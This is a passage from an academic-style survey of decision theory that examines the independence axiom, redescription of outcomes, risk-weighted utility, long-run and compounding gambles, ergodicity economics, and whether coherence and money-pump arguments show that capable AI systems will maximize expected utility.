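In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) argues that theorists who want to accommodate the Allais and Ellsberg choices have dropped the wrong axiom. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, Seidenfeld holds that giving up independence makes an agent incoherent over a sequence of choices, but giving up completeness does not, at least in a theory by the philosopher Isaac Levi.

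The incoherence concerns options the agent considers equally good. Once one of the 11 tickets has come up, Rhoda is indifferent between the gamble on $5 million and a sure amount with a utility of 1.653. But before the draw, replacing the gamble with that amount raises the value of her position from 0.990 to 1.008, so she no longer prefers a sure million to her position.

In Levi's theory, an agent that cannot settle on one set of probabilities and utilities keeps several, and may choose any option that maximizes expected utility under at least one set. Two options are equally good only if they have the same expected utility under every set, and then they remain equal inside any mixture. An agent that is undecided about the utility of $1 million can still make the Allais choices, taking L1 from one pair and L4 from the other, without preferring either to its alternative.

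Seidenfeld's argument assumes that replacing an option at a later choice with an equally good one never changes whether a plan is acceptable. Critics could say this begs the question, so he gave a separate proof of it. Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that the proof is invalid. Seidenfeld answered that the proof covers only agents whose preferences are stable over time, and Rabinowicz replied in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000) by clarifying what stability means. Machina's agents can easily reject the assumption, because the risks they have already run affect which options are equally good for them. A sophisticated agent ignores those risks when it chooses, so it has a much harder time rejecting the assumption.

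*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice* treats Seidenfeld's contrast as relevant to those who deny that a sure loss matters. For those who think it does matter, Gustafsson's money pump for completeness targets agents like Levi's.

The table sets each condition beside the consistency it secures. All but the last two rows assume complete and transitive preferences that respect dominance.

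| Condition on preferences | Consistency property it keeps | Loss that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent never declines free information, and no series of acceptable trades leads it to a dominated result | None of those described here |
| Betweenness | A sophisticated bidder stays in an ascending auction exactly up to its value; an agent that follows its best plan can recombine equally good plans | Declining free information; paying to prevent later offers |
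| Quasiconvexity | A naive agent with certain wealth never trades its way to a dominated result | Certain losses from risky starting positions; fees paid by sophisticated agents |
| Quasiconcavity | Karni and Safra's auction has an equilibrium among sophisticated bidders | Bids that differ from values; certain losses for naive agents that strictly like mixtures |
| Dominance alone | The agent accepts information that reveals the best option, and defers to a human who is never wrong | All of the losses above |
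| Independence without completeness, in Levi's theory | Equally good options remain interchangeable at later choices | Losses through choices between options it cannot compare |

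## Whether redescribing the outcomes restores independence

All the losses described so far depend on the agent's preferences really violating independence. But as Thornley argued about disappointment, someone who makes the Allais choices may only seem to violate it, because the list of prizes leaves out something they care about.

### Splitting "nothing" in two

L2 and L4 both pay nothing on the single ticket. Someone who chose L2 and draws that ticket has passed up a sure million and may regret it bitterly. Someone who chose L4 has less to regret, because L3 would probably have paid nothing too. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine a defence that treats these as two different outcomes:

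| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | Nothing, after passing up a sure million | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | Nothing |
| L4 | Nothing | $5M | Nothing |

L2 and L4 no longer have the same outcomes on the first 11 tickets, so independence does not connect the two choices and a utility function can fit both. Suppose getting nothing without regret has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.3. L4 then beats L3 by 0.13 to 0.11, and L1 beats L2 if getting nothing after passing up a sure million has a utility below −2. The regret must therefore lower utility by more than twice as much as $1 million raises it. If $5 million has a utility of 2, the regret must lower utility by more than nine times as much as $1 million raises it.

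Baccelli and Mongin object that this defence is incomplete. A regretful agent that chose L1 should also feel regret when one of the ten tickets comes up, since L2 would have paid $5 million. They add the missing regrets and apply a standard rule, minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is u($5M) − u($1M) for L1 and u($1M) − u($0) for L2. L3 has the same largest regret as L1, and L4 the same as L2, so an agent that picks L1 by this rule also picks L3. Other theories that compare lotteries ticket by ticket don't produce the Allais choices either.

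Disappointment works better, because it depends on what else the same lottery might have paid. In a 1988 theory by David Bell, it grows with how far the prize falls below the lottery's average payment. Winning nothing falls $1.39 million short of the average for L2 but only $0.5 million short for L4, so a very cautious agent can choose L1 and L4. This agent still violates the sure-thing principle for money. The principle holds for combinations of money and disappointment, but only because L1 and L2 no longer give the same outcome on the 89 tickets, so it does not apply to them. For Baccelli and Mongin, this is not enough to defend the axiom, because if the axiom is a norm of rationality and the Allais choices are rational, the axiom should help to explain the choices.

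### Outcomes joined with what might have been

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, generalize the redescription. It applies to decisions like a doctor's choice between a new drug and the standard treatment. A doctor who wants above all to do no harm may think it worse to kill a patient with the new drug than to lose one whom the drug would have saved. The doctor's utility then depends on the decision, what happened to the patient, and what would have happened under the other treatment. Koch and colleagues treat each such combination as a single outcome and show that preferences over lotteries on these combinations satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if and only if they can be represented by the expectation of a counterfactual utility function. This is the original theorem applied to longer descriptions of outcomes,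 so it needs no new proof.

Koch and colleagues are responding to a 2025 article by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who argued that such utilities violate the axioms and lead to absurd advice. In Gelman and Mikhaeil's example, you must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The first has a 1/6 chance of killing you and the second a 1/7 chance. Your utility is 1 if you choose the first gun and survive when the second would have killed you, ½ if you choose the second and survive when the first would have killed you, and 0 otherwise. If the guns are independent, the first has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so you should choose the more dangerous gun. Koch and colleagues answer that the same numbers make sense for a judge who can release an arrestee or impose cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest in 14% of cases and cause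 one in 12%, and a judge might reasonably give more weight to harm that the state causes.

They also apply the theorem to the common-ratio choices: $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Let y be what the agent wins and y′ what the other lottery would have paid. An earlier formula of Bell's sets utility at

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − y′)),

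so regret grows much faster than the pleasure of having chosen well. If λ is 0.003 and the lotteries are independent, the sure $3,000 is worth about 2,985 and the 80% chance of $4,000 about 1,580. In the other pair, the chance of $4,000 is worth about −820 and the chance of $3,000 about −23,700. The agent makes both of the common choices. It violates independence over amounts of money, but not over amounts joined with their alternatives.

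The result depends on how the draws are related. Suppose a single draw gives the first pair of lotteries a 25% chance of taking place, and both pay nothing otherwise. The final probabilities are those of the second pair, but the gap between the agent's values for the two options is now exactly a quarter of what it was originally, so the agent takes the chance of $3,000. Baccelli and Mongin note that regret theory in general yields the Allais choices only when each lottery has its own draw. Regret therefore cannot explain why someone would choose L1 and L4 when the same numbered ticket settles both options.

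Preferences that satisfy the axioms over the longer descriptions can be cyclic over what the agent actually receives. Koch and colleagues describe three lotteries with equally likely prizes: A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. An agent that wants only to do better than the lottery it passed up prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the preferred lottery in each pair pays more with probability 5/9. On the longer description there is no cycle, since A chosen over B is a different outcome from A chosen over C. Koch and colleagues also show that choices between pairs are transitive under every possible correlation only if the counterfactual part of the utility is the same whichever option the agent picks, in which case it cancels out and doesn't affect the choice.

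One further axiom prevents counterfactuals from affecting preferences. The axiom requires indifference between two situations in which the agent makes the same decision and has the same chances of each actual result, whatever the alternatives would have brought. Someone who finds the Allais choices reasonable can therefore reject this axiom and keep independence over the redescribed outcomes.

In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) call a similar assumption ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. They think it is often false. If two patients need the same kidney and one of them dies, the death seems less bad if a fair lottery decided who got the kidney. They represent such preferences using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their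 probabilities. They add propositions about what would have happened, and the agent then maximizes this average. Bradley and Stefánsson don't call this expected utility, but Koch and colleagues use that name for something very close to it, so part of the disagreement is about words.

Ethical actualism does not imply independence. Rhoda, the agent with R(p) = p², can value a million dollars the same whatever else might have happened. She violates independence because of how she combines the values of outcomes. She need not feel any regret, so redescription has to work differently for her than for an agent who does.

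### Rewriting risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed treating each prize in each lottery as a separate outcome, such as "$1 million from L2". The new utility of each outcome is the amount the prize contributes to the lottery's risk-weighted value, divided by the prize's probability. Multiplying each new utility by its probability and adding the results gives back the risk-weighted value, so Rhoda maximizes the expectation of the new utility.

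Buchak argued that every attempt to restore independence by redescribing the outcomes faces a dilemma. If outcomes can be distinguished in any way and assigned any utilities, almost any utilities and probabilities can be attributed to the agent. If the rules are stricter, they produce contradictory results. For example, if two prizes in a lottery both have utility 5, the same prize might get a new utility of 6 or 5, depending on which prize is ranked first. Pettigrew avoids this by combining all prizes of equal utility before calculating their new utilities, which gives both prizes 5.5. Buchak concedes that this escapes the dilemma.

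Her remaining objection concerns what the new numbers mean. The zero point of Rhoda's original utility function is arbitrary, so adding 1 to every utility, or subtracting 1, should change nothing. Here is the effect on the new utilities for L2:

| Prize in L2 | Rhoda's weight ÷ probability | Original utilities 0, 1, 2 | Original utilities 1, 2, 3 | Original utilities −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
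| Nothing | 0.0199 ÷ 0.01 = 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 | −1.99 |
| $1M | 0.9701 ÷ 0.89 = 1.09 | 1.09 | 2.18 | 0 |
| $5M | 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All three versions represent the same preferences over lotteries, but $5 million ranks second in version one, last in version two and first in version three. If there is a fact about how Rhoda ranks these outcomes, the new utilities do not capture it. Buchak concludes that they combine how much Rhoda values a prize with how much weight she gives to worse results, two attitudes that Buchak's own theory separates.

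Pettigrew wanted to redescribe the outcomes partly because of a separate argument for expected utility, which treats an option's value as an estimate of what it will turn out to be worth. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads, another pays 100 on tails, and declining both is worth 50. Rhoda values each bet at 25, and an expected utility maximizer values each at 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors total 6,250 for Rhoda and 5,000 for the other agent. Buchak replies that this shows a flaw in a set of estimates. It does not show that Rhoda will ever choose an option that is worse however the coin lands.

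The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers Pettigrew's approach, which keeps the simple rule and puts the restrictions on the utility function. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) report in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that Richard Bradley's 2017 book also largely endorses redescription as a defence against the Allais and Ellsberg choices. For Rhoda, though, the restrictions would only restate Buchak's formula, because they allow exactly the same preferences, including the ones that make Rhoda refuse free information.

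### When every preference fits

Without restrictions, redescribing outcomes can make any preferences fit expected utility theory. Let V be any function that ranks lotteries. If we label every outcome with the lottery it came from, and give each outcome of lottery X the utility V(X), then the expected utility of X is V(X). This method works for all the theories in the earlier sections, and also for a ranking of lotteries by the alphabetical order of their names.

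The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that unconstrained reinterpretation leaves expected utility theory "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". No choice could count as evidence against independence, and the axiom would never give anyone a reason to choose differently. The axioms would still constrain preferences over lotteries that mix the new outcomes freely, but some of these lotteries could never be offered. For example, nobody can be offered a certainty of "nothing, after passing up a sure million", because that outcome arises only from a gamble the agent had some chance of winning.

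John Broome showed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that transitivity has the same problem. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. He explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, so it differs from staying home when he could have gone to Rome. Treating these as two different outcomes removes the cycle, but a similar redescription could remove any cycle.

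Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward is a good reason to avoid staying home, Maurice's preferences are transitive. If it isn't, he has only three outcomes and his preferences are cyclic. Broome also suggests a version that allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes when no good reason favours either. Both versions make the axioms meaningful again, but they require a judgment about which preferences are reasonable in themselves, whereas many decision theorists hold that rationality requires only that preferences fit together.

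The philosopher James Dreier objected that a good reason may not be the agent's own. Maurice might never have thought about cowardice and might just not have noticed the cycle. Dreier would therefore count only the distinctions the agent cares about, and would ask the agent which those are. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the available principles, but doubt that it helps with the Allais choices, because few people would recognize the relabelled table as a description of what they had in mind. Mamou argues that decision theory assumes a description that contains everything relevant to the agent, and that judging the description needs a separate theory.

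Under either Broome's or Dreier's principle, the defence covers only some of the people who make the Allais choices. Someone who would suffer from losing a sure million may satisfy independence, but someone like Rhoda, who cares only about money and gives extra weight to bad results, violates it.

### What this means for predictions about AI

The same issue arises for arguments about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, for example, begins with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI with these preferences could be described, like Maurice, as caring about which topping it turned down. More generally, any program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances maximizes expected utility under a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which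 the program acts as it does and 0 to every other.

If utilities may depend on whole histories, the prediction that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility rules out almost nothing. It is informative only if someone says in advance what the utilities depend on. If utilities depend only on the money an AI ends up with, the prediction implies that an AI that chooses L1 over L2 will also choose L3 over L4, which an experimenter can check.

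Broome's principle is not much help in predicting an AI's behaviour, because an AI may respond to differences that no one would consider a good reason for anything. Dreier's principle is better suited to prediction, since it concerns the differences that affect the agent's choices. But to apply it, a forecaster must already know what the AI cares about.

Redescribing the outcomes also does not protect an agent from losing money to a trader. Rhoda would pay up to $9,900 in the Independence Money Pump, however finely her outcomes were described. The argument that advanced AI systems will satisfy independence because they will avoid such losses must therefore be about independence over money or other resources, which is the version Rhoda violates.

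## Whether a long run of gambles leads back to expected utility

Most agents will never meet a trader with a money pump, but every agent makes many risky choices. Some authors argue that facing many such choices is enough to bring an agent that violates independence back to expected utility. If the agent evaluates its gambles together, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so it has little reason to be cautious.

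### One bet and a hundred

*Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) starts from a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer cannot have both preferences if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series.

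An agent with R(p) = p² and utility linear in money does have both. It values the single bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25. It values any lottery at the average of the worse of two independent draws, because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. A hundred bets with W wins pay 300W − 10,000 dollars. W averages 50, but the smaller of two independent values of W averages 47.183, so the agent values the series at about $4,155.

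| Number of bets | Expected value | Value with R(p) = p² | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $41.55 |

The expected value grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the amount the agent deducts for risk grows roughly with the square root of that number, from $75 for one bet to $845 for a hundred.

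The Allais choices can disappear in the same way. With the same utilities as before, Rhoda prefers L1 to L2 in a single choice. But if she faces that choice three times, with independent draws and utilities that add up, she values taking L2 every time at 3.02 and taking L1 every time at 3. She therefore chooses L2, as an expected utility maximizer would.

### Armstrong's theorem

A LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong turns this pattern into a general result. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, takes a utility function as given and measures each lottery by the mean and standard deviation of its utility, the latter being a measure of spread around the mean. Two conditions replace independence:

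- Standard deviation bound: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any lottery with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation below δμ is better than getting (1 − ε)μ for certain.
- No love of risk: a lottery with mean μ > 0 is never better than getting μ for certain.

Suppose the agent can accept or refuse each of n independent lotteries, whose utilities add up. Each has a mean of at least β > 0 and a standard deviation of at most K. The total then has a mean of at least nβ and, because the variances of independent lotteries add, a standard deviation of at most K√n. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore at most K/(β√n), which falls below any δ > 0 once n is large enough. At that point, accepting every lottery is better than getting 1 − ε times the total mean for certain. If the agent refused lotteries that make up more than a fraction ε of the total mean, the rest would be no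 better than that certain amount. So it must accept lotteries that make up at least 1 − ε of the total mean.

The agent with R(p) = p² satisfies the bound, because it never values a lottery more than about 0.58 standard deviations below the lottery's mean. An agent that considers only the worst outcome violates it, since that agent values a hundred of Samuelson's bets at −$10,000, although the chance of a net loss is about 0.04%.

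The theorem constrains the agent's choices as a whole, so the agent can still refuse a few good gambles. It also assumes that the agent makes many choices. A commenter on the post pointed out that subjects in Allais experiments choose only once, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### Thoma's argument against risk-weighted utility

Thoma answers, in effect, that nobody chooses only once. She argues against Buchak's theory, in which R expresses a reasonable attitude to risk, by combining it with two assumptions. The first is that the agent is resolute, as many critics of expected utility recommend. The second is that the agent tries to choose as it would if it considered all the choices of its life together, since a narrower view leaves out something that would change its mind.

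R connects otherwise unrelated choices. Suppose that taking an unreliable train to work instead of cycling has the same utilities as Samuelson's bet. An agent that plans two commutes at a time will cycle on both days, while one that plans three at a time will take the train on all three. Thoma argues that, over a lifetime of small, independent gambles, a resolute agent of this kind will choose approximately like an expected utility maximizer. It would then accept Samuelson's single bet, although the theory was meant partly to make refusing such bets rational.

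Background risk can have this effect even without further choices. An agent with one of Samuelson's bets still unresolved values its position at −$25. Taking a second bet raises the value to −$12.50. Thoma remarks that Samuelson's colleague was probably already taking worse risks by keeping retirement savings in stocks.

If a defender lets the agent choose its own planning horizon, or drops the requirement to be resolute, the same R is compatible with taking all of the bets, some of them or none. R then no longer describes a steady attitude to risk or gives much guidance. A sophisticated agent that learns each result before the next offer, and knows that the hundredth bet is the last, refuses them all, even though it would pay up to $4,155 at the start to bind itself to accept them. Resolute choice protects the agent from money pumps, but it also removes much of the caution it was meant to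 preserve.

### Wilkinson's reply

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson (2022) accepts resolute choice for most of the argument and agrees with Thoma about the limit. If R is continuous and one option has a higher expected value than another, the agent will prefer it once enough other independent gambles follow. But Wilkinson denies that an actual life must come close to this limit.

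How many gambles are enough depends on how favourable they are. Let μ be a gamble's expected advantage over the safe option and σ its standard deviation. In a long series of n such gambles, an agent with R(p) = p² deducts about 0.56σ√n for risk, so it prefers the series to the safe option when

n > 0.32 × (σ/μ)².

For Samuelson's bet, σ is three times μ, and three bets are enough. Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two $50 donations. One pays for surgery that will cure one person of blindness, and the other has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing 101 cases. The second donation's expected advantage is only 0.01 people, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the agent would have to make this choice about 320,000 times before preferring it.

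Large stakes have a similar effect. Suppose the agent has already accepted a hundred of Samuelson's bets and someone offers it one more at a thousand times the stakes, with an even chance of winning $200,000 or losing $100,000. Taking it would lower the value of the agent's position by about $24,600, compared with $25,000 if it had no other bets. Wilkinson's examples of high-stakes decisions are Harry Truman's to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's to research new breeds of wheat. Few people face such decisions more than once, and it matters most in these cases which theory is correct. Wilkinson therefore rejects Thoma's inference that a theory that agrees with expected utility about small stakes is no real alternative to it.

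The agreement has other exceptions. An agent with a convex R prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same mean, however often it faces the choice. If the agent is sophisticated instead of resolute, it also becomes cautious again near the end of its life, when few gambles remain.

Wilkinson also suggests that someone could defend everyday caution by supposing a more cautious R, and that the attitudes required are not very extreme. But they are extreme for Samuelson's bet. If R(p) = pᵏ, the agent refuses a series of a hundred such bets only if k is over 1,000, which means valuing the series at the average of the worst of more than a thousand draws. Wilkinson's reply succeeds for long shots and large stakes, but does little to help someone who wants to keep refusing good small bets. Stefánsson (2018) defends such refusals differently, by arguing that the strongest case against moderate risk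 aversion relies on an assumption its defenders should doubt.

### Gambles that compound

Armstrong's theorem does not cover gains and losses that multiply, an objection raised in *On The Independence Axiom*. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) give the example of a coin flip that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a gambler who began with $100 has an expected wealth of $13,150 but a median of 52 cents, and only a 14% chance of being ahead. The spread grows relative to the mean instead of shrinking, and after 100 rounds the standard deviation is more than 4,000 times the mean.

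In 1956 John Kelly worked out how to bet in such games. The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For this coin the fraction is a quarter. One head and one tail then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and the median after 100 rounds is $186. Logarithms turn the product of the rounds' multipliers into a sum, so the law of large numbers applies, and in the long run the Kelly bettor is almost certain to be richer than someone who always stakes a different fixed fraction. According to *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), Kelly thought this made utility unnecessary, calling it "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was considering.

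But an agent that maximizes expected wealth will still stake everything in every round. This will almost certainly ruin it, but the tiny chance of an enormous fortune makes its expected wealth higher than the Kelly bettor's. An agent can use the law of large numbers to work out what will almost certainly happen, but not to decide how much to care about the remaining cases.

### Does maximizing growth violate independence?

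Ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, treats long-run growth as the aim of choice. Peters and Adamou call a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. They look for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic and treat it as the agent's utility function, though for some processes no such function exists. For the continuous processes they study, the function's slope at wealth x is inversely proportional to the size of random fluctuations at x. The function is linear if fluctuations are the same size at every level of wealth, and logarithmic if they are proportional to wealth. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) therefore treats risk aversion as the best behaviour for a given process and level of wealth.

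The function depends on the process, so the theory can give different recommendations for the same gamble. Suppose an agent with $1,000 is offered an even chance of gaining $500 or losing $400. If the agent will keep gaining or losing these dollar amounts, the theory recommends accepting, because the average gain is $50. If it will instead keep gaining 50% or losing 40% of its wealth, the theory recommends refusing, because one gain and one loss would leave it with $900. *On The Independence Axiom* concludes that the agent violates independence, because its choice between two gambles can depend on whether the third lottery mixed with them is additive or multiplicative.

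A commenter replied that the agent only applies a fixed logarithmic utility of final wealth in changing circumstances. Such an agent uses the Kelly rule when wealth compounds. It is also almost neutral to small additive risks, since ln(W + x) − ln W is close to x/W when x is small compared with wealth W. With $1,000, it would accept an even chance of gaining $50 or losing $40. The post's author answered that the theory requires exact neutrality to additive risks of any size. An agent with logarithmic utility, by contrast, would refuse the gamble of gaining $500 or losing $400 even as a single additive bet. The commenter thought this refusal wiser, since an agent that ignores the size of its losses risks ruin.

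The commenter's reading therefore does not fit the theory exactly, but the author has not shown a violation of independence. For any one process that has a suitable function, the agent maximizes the expectation of that function and so satisfies the axiom. Its ranking changes when the process changes, but independence concerns a single ranking. In a mixture, the agent gets either the gamble or the third lottery, not both, so the third lottery cannot affect how its wealth grows after the gamble. To produce a violation, the theory would need a rule for mixtures of different processes. Another commenter asked what the agent should do when it does not know which kind of bet will come next. A third thought that the theory leaves some lotteries incomparable, which would violate completeness instead.

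Economists have attacked the programme on broader grounds. Ford and Kay, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), argue that growth-optimal choice is always incompatible with expected utility theory and that no general theory can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Connaughton and colleagues (2023) replied that the critique rests on a misunderstanding of how much uncertainty remains in their model, and pointed to laboratory experiments in which the model's predictions differ from those of expected utility theory. Toda, in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (2023), argues that the programme has produced no falsifiable implications. That seems too strong, because Peters and Adamou make a testable prediction that people's apparent utility functions will change when the process does.

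The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* quotes a counterexample that is harder to answer. One process reduces $10,000 to half a cent over three rounds. Another gives a 99.9% chance of $10 million and otherwise nothing. Maximizing average growth favours the first, because the second could leave the agent with zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An agent that follows the rule even here violates continuity, like the person who would not accept any risk of death for a second candy bar.

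### Many decisions and many copies

An artificial agent may make far more decisions than a person and may run as many copies of itself at once. Suppose 100 copies of an agent with R(p) = p² each face Samuelson's bet and pool their money. If a separate coin decides each bet, the agent values accepting them all at $4,155. If one coin decides all the bets, the copies have an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, which the agent values at −$2,500.

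When copies share some of their risk, adding more copies removes only the risk they do not share. Suppose there is an even chance that one coin decides every bet, and that otherwise each copy has its own coin. The value per copy approaches −$6.25 as the number of copies grows, and the agent refuses the bets however many copies there are. With very many copies, it accepts the bets only if the chance of a shared coin is below about 42%. An expected utility maximizer with linear utility accepts in every case. Copies of one program are likely to share its errors, so their results may be far from independent even when they work on separate tasks.

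Shared luck also matters when gains compound. If many copies play the 50% and 40% game with separate coins and pool their wealth after each round, the total grows by close to 5% a round. If they share a coin, staking everything usually shrinks the total by about 5% a round, and the Kelly rule applies to the group as it would to one gambler. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner prove a related result in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*: maximizing growth is equivalent to a utility maximization problem when risks are separate and to a growth-optimal portfolio problem when they are shared.

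These results also depend on what the agent evaluates. If each copy applies R only to its own winnings, all 100 refuse, even with separate coins. If the copies evaluate the pooled result, they accept, and an observer who saw only small, independent gambles could easily mistake them for expected utility maximizers. Their choices would differ from an expected utility maximizer's when the copies shared a risk, or when one decision outweighed all the others.

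## The argument that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility

Many predictions about advanced AI start from the claim that any system that does not maximize expected utility will lose money, time or energy for nothing. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in papers of 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. It has five steps:

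1. Designers and competition will push AI systems to become more capable, and a capable system will not choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
2. A system whose preferences violate completeness, transitivity, continuity or independence will choose a dominated strategy in some situation.
3. Capable systems will therefore satisfy all four axioms.
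4. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, any system that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
5. Capable systems will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility.

The conclusion is only about behaviour, so it could be true of a system that never calculates a utility. The argument is still in use. Levine (2026) tells mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety* that competition may select for agents that look like utility maximizers, because an agent with intransitive preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start.

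Steps 2 and 4 need independence. If a system can violate it without choosing dominated strategies, step 3 establishes only the other three axioms. With continuity in Debreu's sense, the system maximizes some function V of lotteries, which need not be an expected utility. If the system also satisfied betweenness, V would have Dekel's form, and if it satisfied Quiggin and Wakker's axioms, V would be a rank-dependent utility. But the argument gives no reason to expect either. Traders who exploit only naive agents whose wealth is certain would push systems towards quasiconvex preferences, which are compatible with many forms of V.

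### A switch and a coin

Most of Yudkowsky's examples involve no risk. In one of them, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade. Examples like this support consistent exchange rates between goods, but they have no bearing on independence.

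The argument for independence uses a version of the common-ratio choices. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A fair coin is tossed. On heads they get nothing, and on tails they get whichever option a switch selects, initially the sure million. Before the toss, they are choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back.

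This pump works only on a naive agent. An agent that knew about the second offer would foresee moving the switch back and refuse to pay the first penny. To make money from an agent with foresight, the trader must start with the switch on the gamble and charge a fee for locking it there, as in Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump.

The switch also fails against some agents that violate independence. Rhoda, the agent with R(p) = p², values a chance p of a single prize at p² times the prize's utility. Halving the chances in two such gambles divides both values by four, so she never reverses her preference between them and never pays. A trader can exploit her only with other gambles, such as those in which the alternative to playing is $1 million instead of nothing.

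### Whether any theorem supports step 2

Yudkowsky describes the results behind step 2 as a large family of "coherence theorems". He offers the examples in his essay only as illustrations and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems people had cited and found that none establishes step 2. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage link axioms to expected utility and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses from sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

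Wald's theorem does not establish independence either. It describes a policy by its expected utility in each possible state of the world, so it assumes that the agent averages utilities wherever it knows the chances. It also guarantees probabilities for only one decision problem at a time. With Ellsberg's urn, betting on red rather than black is an undominated policy, and so is betting on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". But no single set of probabilities makes both bets strictly better than their alternatives.

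Omohundro's argument about risk has a similar gap. He presented it as a simpler variant of Green's argument, but EJT points out that Green assumes all the other axioms.

Several readers objected to the post's title. One compared it to declaring that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions sometimes fail, and doubted that many of the people quoted in the post believed every advanced AI must maximize expected utility. EJT replied that the post attacks a weaker claim, that every agent that does not maximize expected utility will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Whatever the theorems are called, step 2 needs further premises, such as decision-tree separability. Philosophers defend these premises as requirements of rationality, but a forecaster needs them to be true of the machines people will build.

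### Completeness as the weaker link

EJT concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone has a job offer in Lisbon and cannot rank it against a job in Oslo, even after small changes in salary. A recruiter offers to swap the Lisbon job for the Oslo job, and then to swap that for the Lisbon job at slightly lower pay. The person has no preference against either swap, so they might accept both and end up with the Lisbon job at lower pay, but their preferences do not require them to accept both.

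Gustafsson, who returned to the subject in 2025, set out in the 2022 book to design a pump that does force a loss. Under decision-tree separability, it cannot be a mistake to accept the second swap. Accepting both swaps is a mistake, so Gustafsson infers that the first one must be. This yields a rule of precaution: take an option if the alternative is a later choice between a worse version of it and something you cannot compare with it. Four offers in sequence show how the rule can cost money:

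1. Take Lisbon less one fee, or go on.
2. Take Lisbon less two fees, or go on.
3. Take Oslo, or go on.
4. Take Oslo less one fee, or take Lisbon.

At the third offer, going on leads to a choice between Oslo less a fee and Lisbon, so the rule requires the person to take Oslo. At the first offer, going on therefore leads to a choice between Lisbon less two fees and Oslo, and the rule requires the person to take Lisbon less one fee. They could have had Lisbon for free by going on every time.

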